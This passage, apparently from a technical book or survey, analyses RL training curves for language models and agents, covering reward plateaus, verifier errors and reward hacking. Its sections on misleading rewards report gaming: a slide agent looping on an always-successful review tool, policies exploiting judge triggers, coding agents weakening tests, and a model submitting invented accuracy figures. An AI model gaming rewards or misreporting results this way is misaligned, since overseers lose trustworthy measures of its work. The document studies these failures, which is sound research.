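Suppose a reward gives 70% of its weight to correctness and 30% to formatting. At first 40% of the answers are correct and 10% are well formatted, so the mean reward is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.31. Later only 35% are correct but all are well formatted, so the mean reward is 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.545. The mean reward has risen by about three quarters while accuracy has fallen five percentage points. With perfect formatting, accuracy could fall below 2% before the mean reward returned to 0.31.

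GRPO can raise reward without improving performance. For example, if all five attempts at a hard question are wrong but two are well formatted, the advantages depend only on formatting.

Plotting each part of the reward separately shows the problem. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* for an agent that searches the literature and writes peer reviews. The agent's reward is a plain sum of the parts below.

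| Part of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Required sections and length | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Number of search steps within a target range | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Citations match the reference list | −0.93 | 0.79 |
| References appear in the search results | −0.82 | 0.86 |
| Similarity to a human review | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Total | 0.05 | 3.97 |

*Scores on held-out papers, from Su and colleagues. The similarity row applies the reward's own scaling to the published scores.*

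The format and tool rewards reached their maximum within about 100 steps. Su and colleagues say that these two rewards and the citation reward caused the early jump in total reward, but by their figures the citation reward accounted for nearly nine tenths of the three rewards' combined gain. The rewards for genuine references and for similarity to human reviews rose slowly over the rest of the run.

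Similarity, the only part of the reward that compares the substance of a review with an expert's, contributed 7% of the total increase. People preferred the trained agent's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, against 80% for the untrained model. All the published win rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 comparisons per system. If that was the number, the difference is a single comparison. The trained agent is more useful because it stopped inventing references, but its reviews improved much less than the increase in total reward suggests.

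### A search agent with a five-part reward

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose accuracy fell while its reward looked healthy. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model, and its reward was

F1 + a × grounding − b × cost − c × redundancy − d × invalid actions

where a to d are weights. F1 compares the answer with the reference answer, and grounding measures how far the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages. The penalties are for the number of tool calls, for similar queries and for malformed calls. Every term counts whether or not the answer is right.

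At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions correctly. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but held-out accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with responses growing until the software cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The book's preface describes a reward that "climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell", which is less precise than this timeline. Accuracy was still good at step 500, and by step 1,302 the training score had collapsed too.

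Verma diagnoses reward hacking, saying the agent collected points for good behaviour, partly by searching a lot, and neglected correctness. Heavy searching is inconsistent with the timeline, which shows about one query per question at step 1,000, and with the reward, which penalised extra calls. More likely, the agent learned to search once and answer using words from the results. That earns the grounding points with hardly any penalty, but it fails on questions that need a second search.

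The remedy was to make the behaviour terms depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + g × (behaviour terms), with g = F1/(1 + e^(−F1))

The gate g is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A wrong answer with 0.3 points for behaviour therefore scores 0.3 under the plain sum and 0 with the gate. The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a failure after ten searches scores the same as a failure after one. The advantage of a smooth gate is that nearly correct answers earn partial credit. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but the policy gradient never differentiates the reward.

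The second collapse shows only that a higher length limit was not enough to prevent a collapse, though Verma takes it as proof that the structure of the reward was to blame. In a later comparison, a run without the gate did not collapse but performed worse, while a run rewarded by F1 alone collapsed and flooded the search tool with calls. Verma therefore credits the gate with improving learning, not with preventing collapse. The drop in accuracy and the collapse may have had different causes.

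The size of the drop is also uncertain. Verma at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each test set. One checkpoint of a later version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions with samples of that size, but 55.6% and 35.0% with 500 questions from each. The 95% margin of error is about ±16 points for 36 questions and ±4.4 points for 500.

Even in the larger evaluations, with 500 questions per set, the same model averaged 30.8% in one and 23.1% in another, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. This gap is wider than the reported fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The fall could still be real if both checkpoints were evaluated on the same test. But if those two averages each came from six sets of 36 questions, the difference between them would have a standard error of about four percentage points, and chance could explain much of the fall.

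In another of Verma's runs, by contrast, held-out accuracy improved strongly after a rewrite of the search tool's description, while the training reward barely moved.

### A slide agent that made no slides

Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) give much clearer evidence in *Learning to Present*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to research a topic, plan a set of slides and build them. The model had 14 tools and up to 35 turns. One tool, review_deck, reports on the current slides and always returns a success message, even if there are no slides.

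| Training steps | Mean training reward | Slide quality at a saved checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | 0.724 (step 200) |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | 0.0 (step 300) |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0.0 (step 1,000) |

*Quality runs from 0 to 1. From Kumar and Arunachalam.*

At step 200 the agent completed 46 of 48 presentations, and its quality score was well above that of an untrained model of similar size, which scored 0.544. At step 300 it took two useful actions and then called review_deck for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000 it called review_deck on all 35 turns and made no slides. Most of the rise in training reward came after the best checkpoint.

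The final agent still received positive reward when tested. The reward for each call is the change in slide quality, plus 0.01 if the call succeeds, so 35 reviews give 35 × 0.01 = 0.35. Kumar and Arunachalam say this bonus was one cause of the collapse. But a presentation of quality 0.724 finished in 22 turns would receive about 1.0, including a bonus of 0.1 for finishing. Repeating reviews was a poor strategy even under this reward, so the bonus for successful calls does not fully explain the collapse.

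The training reward used a different scale, with −2 for output the software could not parse, −1 for a failed call and supposedly a positive score for a successful one. The highest and lowest batch means in the paper all match multiples of 1/16, allowing for rounding. Batches of 16 attempts would produce this pattern if every attempt scored exactly 0, −1 or −2. If so, the curve measured only whether tool calls worked, and making a good slide earned no more reward than reviewing an empty presentation.

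This would explain both halves of the run. Early on, fewer failed calls meant more finished presentations, so reward and quality improved together. Later, the agent could avoid the remaining failures only by choosing a tool that never fails.

Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the lack of a penalty for departing from the original model and the use of only two attempts per group. With two attempts, any difference in reward becomes advantages of +1 and −1. The paper leaves tests of the remedies to future work, so we don't know how much each cause contributed.

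They acknowledge that they first took the high variance of the reward around step 300 as a sign of healthy variety in behaviour, and that testing the checkpoint proved them wrong. Yet the paper presents the rising curve as evidence of "meaningful policy refinement". It also recommends watching reward and completion rates instead of the loss. In this run the completion rate would have shown the problem, since it fell from 95.8% at step 200 to zero at step 300.

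### Errors in the checker

A reward for correctness alone can mislead if the verifier (the program or model that checks the answer) makes mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

Let p be the true success rate, a the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and b the share of right answers that it rejects. The mean measured reward is

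a + (1 − a − b)p

If a grader rewards 10% of failed attempts (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of successful ones (b = 0.2), an improvement in the true success rate p from 0.40 to 0.60 raises the measured reward from 0.38 to 0.52. The measured gain is 0.14, while the true gain is 0.20. But as long as a and b stay fixed and add up to less than 1, measured reward cannot rise unless the true success rate does.

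Random errors behave roughly like this and mostly slow learning. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Tolerance varies by model, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. At 50%, the formula's factor is zero and the reward carries no information about correctness, although some Qwen models have improved even on random rewards.

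Measured reward can rise without any improvement in accuracy if the policy increases a by learning what makes the verifier accept a wrong answer. In the example, if a rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while the accuracy p stays at 0.40, the measured reward rises from 0.38 to 0.68.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately produced this effect in arithmetic tasks by adding simple triggers to an otherwise correct verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier. When the trigger was an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on the reward the trigger added multiplied by how often the model produced it before training. A rare verifier error can therefore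 be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the policy ever produces the output that triggers it.

Similar failures occur without planted triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Measured and true reward diverged at about step 250 with a rule-based logic checker and near step 450 with a fine-tuned judge, so a developer who checked the true reward only at step 200 would have missed both divergences.

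Some verifier errors raise the reward without changing what the policy learns. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi identified, before training, which programming tasks had tests that accepted wrong programs. They report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected held-out accuracy. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps, and there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the errors.

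Nearly all of this evidence comes from single-turn tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and Gupta and Joshi found none on verifier error in agent training. The slide agent is therefore a useful addition, with a tool's success message serving as the faulty verifier.

### Reading trajectories beside scores

A developer can look for exploits by reading what the agent did. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited a 4-billion-parameter coding agent this way in *FrogNano*. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5% over four rounds of further training.

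The audit first applied simple rules, which flagged 21.3% of trajectories as suspicious for actions such as editing test files or searching a project's history for later changes. Three language models then judged the flagged cases by majority vote and confirmed 2.5% of trajectories as attempted reward hacks. Most false alarms were ordinary work, such as reading old changes to find when a bug appeared. The most common real attempt was to weaken a test, which could not succeed because the grading software restored the original test files.

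Kim and colleagues state that no attempt succeeded, but their report is inconsistent. One appendix lists 546 of 2,499 trajectories as flagged and 31 (1.2%) as confirmed, while a figure caption gives the rate of attempts as 3.07%. Another appendix presents a "confirmed effective" hack. The audit defines "effective" as behaviour that could plausibly have changed the score, so this case doesn't prove that a hack succeeded, but it contradicts an effective-hack rate of exactly zero.

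Even if every confirmed attempt had succeeded, 3% of trajectories could not account for a gain of 12.4 points. The judges reviewed only the trajectories that the rules had flagged, so some exploits may have gone undetected. The audit covered benchmark runs, so it provides little evidence about how the agent earned its reward in training.

Incomplete tests are a separate problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a fix that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. An agent can submit such a fix without trying to cheat, and a search for suspicious behaviour would not find it.

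Trajectories can also provide evidence of improvement. In matched attempts at the same tasks, Kim and colleagues' agent checked its work 53.4% of the time before training and 94.3% afterwards. A simple measure of tool use is the share of successes that involved the tool. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports that 87% of the correct training trajectories under its own method, TACA, used the code interpreter. But an agent may earn more reward without gathering better information, so a tool call alone is not enough to show improvement.

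### How common these failures are

The slide agent's run shows that reward can rise even as quality falls to zero. The two case reports cannot show how often this happens, since both concern small models and describe runs that were written up because they failed.

Repeated runs give a better idea of how much chance matters. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained against the same judge with ten random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. A researcher who tried only one seed would have had an even chance of missing the problem. In another experiment, eight models could overwrite the software that tested their programs, and only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

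The same uncertainty affects claims about remedies. Verma estimates that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about five points. If that is right, detecting a true five-point difference between two rewards takes about 16 runs with each by the standard formula, far more than these reports contain.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 finished models exploited shortcuts in multi-step tasks. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one case, R1-Zero read the script that checked its submission, found that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

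DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining, exploited shortcuts in only 0.6% of cases. This suggests that reinforcement learning on outcome rewards encourages such exploits, but the two models differ in all their later training, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. A finished model's exploit rate also does not show how many training curves were misleading.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers publish a more trustworthy score alongside the training reward, and measure the verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. If developers did this for their successful runs as well as their failures, researchers could count how often the two scores diverge.

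## Explanations of reward plateaus

Reward can also stay flat while an agent improves. A reward plateau, a stretch of training in which mean reward stays roughly constant, can mean that the model has learned all it can, but it can equally come from the choice of tasks, a length limit or a fault in the training software, each of which needs a different remedy.

### Groups with identical outcomes

When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, GRPO has no contrast to learn from. Suppose that the reward is 1 or 0, the policy solves a task with probability p, and the software samples G independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

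probability of identical outcomes = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.98 or 0.02 | 92% | 85% | 72% |

*Share of groups with identical outcomes.*

A task that the policy nearly always solves therefore provides as little training signal as one it almost never solves. A developer needs to know which kind is more common, because the remedy is to add harder tasks in the first case and easier tasks in the second.

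Mean reward does not determine how many groups have identical outcomes. If a policy solves every task 70% of the time, about 6% of its groups of eight rollouts have identical outcomes. If it instead solves 70% of the tasks 98% of the time and the other 30% only 5% of the time, the mean reward is still 0.70, but 79% of the groups have identical outcomes. For a task with success rate p, the probability of identical outcomes is p^8 + (1 − p)^8. This is convex in p, so 6% is the lowest possible share for a mean of 0.7. The share reaches 100% if every task is either certain or impossible.

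Wang and colleagues counted these outcomes for their customer-service agents, which made eight attempts at each task. With plain GRPO on airline tasks, every attempt succeeded in 45.3% of groups and every attempt failed in 11.8%. A success rate of about 0.91 on every task would produce the first figure but almost no groups in which every attempt failed, so the training set almost certainly contained both tasks the agents had mastered and very hard ones.

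To remedy this, they had a language model write harder versions of mastered tasks, easier versions of unsolved ones and new tasks based on the agent's mistakes. The share of mixed groups on the airline tasks rose from 43.0% to 56.7%, and the test pass rate rose from 76.2% to 81.2%. However, more mixed groups do not always mean more learning. In banking, training on a set of tasks written beforehand led to a pass rate of 58.3%, compared with 55.8% for plain GRPO on the original tasks, even though the agent passed every attempt in over half of the groups on the new set.

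A task can also move between producing identical outcomes on every attempt and producing mixed ones. Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, trained search agents on 10,000 questions and returned each question with identical outcomes to the pool for another try. By the end, returned questions supplied about three quarters of the groups of attempts that the agents learned from. This share is high partly because the method removes a question once the agent has learned from it, so fresh questions run out. Chance also plays a part, since with four attempts per question, an agent that solves a question 30% of the time gets identical outcomes about a quarter of the time, even if its ability never changes.

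The method still brought modest gains for the same number of attempts. Average accuracy on seven question sets was 66.0% instead of 64.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 71.3% instead of 68.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model. The two models had too little training signal for different reasons. Questions that were too hard remained the largest group for the smaller model, while nearly half of the questions sampled for the larger model became too easy.

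### How task selection changes the curve

Some training software drops groups with identical outcomes. If it also leaves them out of the reward curve, the mean reward for a task with success rate p becomes

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

When filtering keeps only groups with both successes and failures, the expected mean reward for groups of eight attempts is 0.82 if the success rate p is 0.9. It can never exceed 7/8, or 0.875, because each remaining group contains at least one failure. A curve that levels off just below 0.875 may therefore come from an agent that solves nearly every task. In the example with 70% easy and 30% hard tasks, filtering lowers the plotted reward from 0.70 to 0.51 without any change in the policy.

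Removing easy tasks has a similar effect. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently dropped any mathematics problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%. If a model has a pass rate of 95% on two-fifths of its problems and 40% on the rest, dropping the easier group lowers the mean from 0.62 to 0.40. In their experiments, dropping easy problems raised the predicted plateau in held-out accuracy.

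An adaptive curriculum goes further by choosing new tasks to suit the current policy. *Search-RSI* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about images by searching. Every 20 steps, the current policy attempted each newly generated question four times, and only questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others could join the training pool. The software also updated the search index with the facts needed to answer them. The full method included some supervised training on the agent's own successful attempts.

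| Training questions | Reward, step 100 | Reward, step 200 | Held-out accuracy, step 100 | Held-out accuracy, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | 0.66 | 0.71 | 68.6% | 69.6% |
| New questions, no facts added | 0.55 | 0.47 | 68.6% | 69.2% |
| Search-RSI, reinforcement learning only | 0.52 | 0.53 | 75.4% | 78.3% |
| Search-RSI, full method | 0.52 | 0.52 | 76.2% | 79.6% |

*From Lv and colleagues.*

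Reward barely changed under Search-RSI, yet held-out accuracy rose by about three points. As the agent mastered old questions, the curriculum added new ones at the limit of its ability. The run with a fixed pool of questions had the highest training reward but finished ten points behind the full method in held-out accuracy.

Lv and colleagues write that most groups in the fixed pool had identical outcomes because reward was near 0.7. A mean of 0.7 does not imply this, as the calculation above shows. Their explanation would be right if the pool had split into very easy and very hard questions, but they do not report what share of groups had identical outcomes.

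Reward fell in the run with no added facts partly because the index lacked the answers to some of the new questions. These unanswerable questions made up 30% of failed attempts at step 100 and 41% at step 200. If the reward equals the success rate, their share of all attempts grew from 13.5% to 22%, which explains about 0.05 of the 0.08 fall in reward.

The paper argues that training penalised correct searches on these questions. Under plain GRPO, the answer reward cannot penalise them, because every attempt fails and so every advantage is zero. The paper's usual algorithm also gives credit for intermediate steps, which could create such penalties. But Search-RSI's lead over this run was almost the same with plain GRPO (10.2 points) as with the usual algorithm (10.4), so the penalties probably explain little of the lead.

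### Limits on turns and tokens

A limit on turns or tokens caps the reward at the share of tasks that the agent can finish within that limit. If a quarter of the questions need more than ten rounds of search, an agent limited to ten rounds, like the one in Search Self-play, cannot score above 75% without guessing.

The truncation rate, the share of attempts that the software cuts off, is the obvious check, but it can mislead. A low rate does not rule out a harmful limit, because an agent whose long attempts always failed may have learned to stop early. A high rate may come from an agent that is repeating itself, which a higher limit will not fix. Some software also interrupts attempts in a way that the truncation rate can miss. Khatri and colleagues, for example, interrupted long reasoning by inserting a sentence saying that time was up. The model then gave its answer, so these attempts can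 look complete unless the interruptions are logged separately.

Khatri and colleagues also found that raising the output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to higher final accuracy, so an early comparison would have favored the lower limit. Testing one saved checkpoint under several limits, as proposed earlier for tool calls, can reveal that a limit is restricting the agent's performance. Even if a higher limit brings no immediate gain, it may help after further training, as the agent learns to use the extra tokens.

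### Lost variety in sampling

Training can also stall because the policy stops trying alternatives. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time because it splits its attempts between a search that works and one that doesn't. If updates from other tasks make it settle on the failing search, every attempt fails and GRPO has no success to reinforce.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that a 14-billion-parameter model's responses became somewhat less varied after training on mathematics. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions and used a language model to identify the approach in each response. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 afterwards.

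Developers more often track variety through entropy, which they calculate from the policy's probabilities for the next token:

H = average of −Σⱼ π(j) log π(j)

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and the average runs over positions in the sampled responses. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice between tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. For agents, the average should leave out text returned by tools, because the policy did not generate it.

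In 2025, Cui and colleagues proposed a formula that relates entropy to performance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives it as

R = −a exp(H) + b

where R is performance and a and b are constants estimated from data. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so for positive a the formula implies a ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, performance is 0.26 at an entropy of 1, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.60 at zero. A run that has used up nearly all its entropy would then have little left to gain. *LightReasoner* (2025) summarises the related finding that, without deliberate control, entropy often collapses early and performance stops improving too soon.

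The formula does not establish that low entropy causes the plateau. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that studies conflict on how entropy affects performance. It explains that entropy falls when the responses the policy already favours tend to be correct, and rises when correct responses tend to be unlikely. An agent that becomes reliable on tasks it could already solve will therefore lose entropy as its reward approaches the maximum. This is harmless unless the agent also stops solving tasks it used to solve sometimes. Measuring entropy also does not detect template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning still varies between samples but no longer depends on the task.

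The implied ceiling applies only if the relationship between entropy and performance stays the same. Developers can also intervene to control entropy. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method for preserving or reducing entropy as training requires, and reports competitive results in mathematics and agentic tool calling. These results are some evidence that entropy control can work for agents, but the paper does not test whether the formula predicts agents' ceilings.

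### Estimating a ceiling from compute

Khatri and colleagues estimate the ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to accuracy and computing time:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing time used so far, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

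The curve was fitted to accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems instead of training reward, so task selection could not distort it. Most fits left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training, because including them made the fits unstable. In the largest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Based on three repeats of a shorter run, the margin of error on the ceiling, the accuracy at which the curve levels off, was about ±0.02.

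The formula also shows how slow progress can look like a plateau. If R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 hours, accuracy is 0.52 after 40,000 hours and about 0.56 after 80,000. The curve could easily look flat over that stretch, although the gap to the ceiling A shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.04.

A fitted ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Before the change, the software that generated responses and the software that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. A developer who saw the run level off near 0.52 could easily have blamed the model or the tasks. The same change made little difference to this model under the final recipe of Khatri and colleagues, so the benefit of higher precision depends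 on the other settings.

A run can appear to have stalled on one held-out test while still improving on another. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, accuracy on outside benchmarks stopped improving while accuracy on held-out problems from the training collection continued to rise.

A close fit does not guarantee a correct ceiling either. Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a formula that has no ceiling:

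R(C) = R₀ + B log(C/C_ref)

B is the slope and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then trained to step 350, using almost twice the compute. A model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and some code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Data from before a run starts to level off may be of little use in predicting where it will level off.

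Both studies trained models on mathematics and code, and Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work. Agents may be harder to predict because their results also depend on turn limits and tools.

A training run can yield a better model than its best checkpoint. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined the weights of two checkpoints from a finished run into a single model. It scored 54.17% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.83% for the best of 19 checkpoints. The difference is only four correct answers out of 120, which could be luck. But the combined model also beat both of its source checkpoints on all nine mathematics tests, averaging 55.35% against 53.26% for the better of the two.

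### Gains after a plateau

A stalled run can improve again when a developer removes an obstacle. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length.

A long plateau can also end without any intervention. For a toy policy that makes one choice and follows the exact policy gradient, the probability p of choosing correctly grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². One factor of p(1 − p) is the size of the gradient, and the other appears because changing the policy's parameter has little effect on p when p is close to 0 or 1.

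If this policy starts at a success rate of 0.1% and trains until it reaches 90%, it spends about 88% of that time below 1% and less than 3% climbing from 10% to 90%. On a plot, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden breakthrough, although nothing about the training changed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the contrast, so the policy spends about 63% of the time below 1% and 16% between 10% and 90%. Real training also depends on luck, because at a success rate of 0.1% all eight attempts fail 99.2% of the time.

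The search agents of Coelho and colleagues provide some evidence of delayed learning on real tasks. Questions on which every attempt had failed later produced groups with both successes and failures, and the number of such questions kept growing until training ended. These gains came gradually across the pool of questions. Any sudden jumps on individual questions would occur at different times and average out to a smooth curve. A plateau with many failed groups therefore doesn't prove that the model can never learn the tasks.

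### Telling the causes apart

The best first check is accuracy on a fixed held-out set, always tested with the same limits and sampling settings, because changes in the training tasks cannot shift its average. If held-out accuracy is rising while the training reward is flat, the plateau probably comes from task selection or filtering. If held-out accuracy is also flat, the other measurements can narrow down the cause, though there may be more than one.

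| Cause of the plateau | What the logs are likely to contain | Measurement that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has mastered most tasks | Many groups in which every attempt succeeds | Success by difficulty is near 1 even on the hardest training tasks |
| Tasks are too hard | Many groups in which every attempt fails; few truncated attempts | Success is near 0 on the hard tasks at every checkpoint, although the tasks are solvable |
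| Tasks are unanswerable | Many groups in which every attempt fails | A check of the search index or environment finds that something needed is missing |
| New tasks keep pace with the agent | Many mixed groups | Accuracy rises on the fixed held-out set |
| The log leaves out groups with identical outcomes | Plotted reward stays between 1/G and 1 − 1/G | The mean over all sampled groups differs from the plotted mean |
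| A turn or token limit is too low | Often a high rate of truncation or forced answers | The same checkpoint does better with a higher limit |
| Sampling has lost variety | Low entropy; tasks that once had mixed outcomes now always fail | An earlier checkpoint still solves some of those tasks |
| The training software has a numerical fault | Many mixed groups, but flat held-out accuracy | The generating and updating software give different probabilities for the same tokens |
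| Progress is slow | Many mixed groups | Held-out accuracy still rises when plotted against the logarithm of compute |

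## Comparisons with the model before reinforcement learning

Researchers can tell whether training created an ability or made the model use an existing one more often only by comparing the trained model with the starting model. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for R1-Zero's reported "aha moment", when the model supposedly learned to stop and reconsider. They gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting model, and used keywords and a language model to look for self-reflective phrases in its responses.

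The base model already wrote self-reflective phrases. In one response it breaks off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Training made these phrases more frequent in R1-Zero, but Liu and colleagues found that responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

### Recovering from a bad prompt

A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt template, the fixed text placed around each question. Liu and colleagues gave five mathematics tests to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that many researchers have used to reproduce R1-Zero. It averaged 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1 template, which describes a conversation and asks for reasoning inside tags, 26.5% with Qwen's own template, and 38.2% with the bare question. They suspect that the model's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question more like that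 data than a question in a template.

The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 33.1% with no template. After training with a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The gain was therefore about 32 points with the R1 template and 7 with no template, although the final models were about equally good. Most of the larger gain came from overcoming the effect of a bad prompt.

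Results with different training questions support this interpretation. With Qwen's template, training on easy grade-school problems gave the best final accuracy, nearly doubling the score on much harder tests. The model can hardly have learned competition mathematics from those problems, so training probably reinforced methods it could already use. With the R1 template, which suited the model badly, accuracy levelled off at a lower value when the set of training questions was narrow.

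### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced one reflective word, "wait", through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that almost never wrote the word. The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the runs, the trained model still used "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, the threshold Kou and colleagues set for near-absence. Other phrases such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it.

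Bad prompts probably inflate the 42.9-point gain by lowering the untrained models' scores. In one of the runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9% to 76.0%, but Liu and colleagues had measured 69.0% for the untrained model on the same test without a template. The final scores are better evidence that a model can score well without writing "wait". One 32-billion-parameter model reached 91.4% and wrote the word four times in 2.4 million tokens.

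Models usually picked up the word from training data. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The model wrote the word about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage that used more selective data, including examples of long reasoning. In another comparison, 14 base models that did not use the word were fine-tuned on reasoning examples, and 13 began using it. The other started its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. These comparisons show the stage of training at which the word appeared, but not which examples were responsible.

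In models that already used the word, reinforcement learning raised its frequency in two runs and lowered it in a third. The frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens in OLMo-3's published run, and from 4.95 to 6.62 in a run with Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. It fell by about a fifth when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own GRPO settings. A higher count can overstate how often a model reconsiders, because the trained OLMo-3 model more often wrote the word several times in a row.

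Kou and colleagues also taught the word to a model that lacked it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions with sentences opening with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not write the word once in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also almost disappeared in a second run with a much higher length limit. This makes it less likely that pressure to be brief removed the word in the first run, where nearly half the responses had hit the limit before GRPO. In these runs, the habit evidently did not help the model earn reward.

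#### The exception

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the only run in which "wait" went from almost absent to common. Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to begin a correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

Kou and colleagues suggest that the habit was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. Even one use in 434,190 tokens may be enough for training to build on. If each update used 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens, the word would appear about twice per update, and training could reinforce it whenever those responses succeeded. Training did not reinforce the word in every run, however. GRPO on the same base model with Kou and colleagues' settings left the frequency at 0.03, and the General-Reasoner recipe applied to a 14-billion-parameter model reached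 only 0.04.

#### What the word signals

A word count cannot show whether a model writes "wait" because it has noticed a mistake. To test this, Kou and colleagues took partial solutions with only correct steps and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and they recorded whether it wrote the word within two sentences. The hit rate, H, is the share of continuations with the word after an error, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share with it after correct steps. Two standard formulas separate how well the word distinguishes errors from how readily the model writes it:

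d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

z converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the model writes the word more readily.

| OLMo-3 | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
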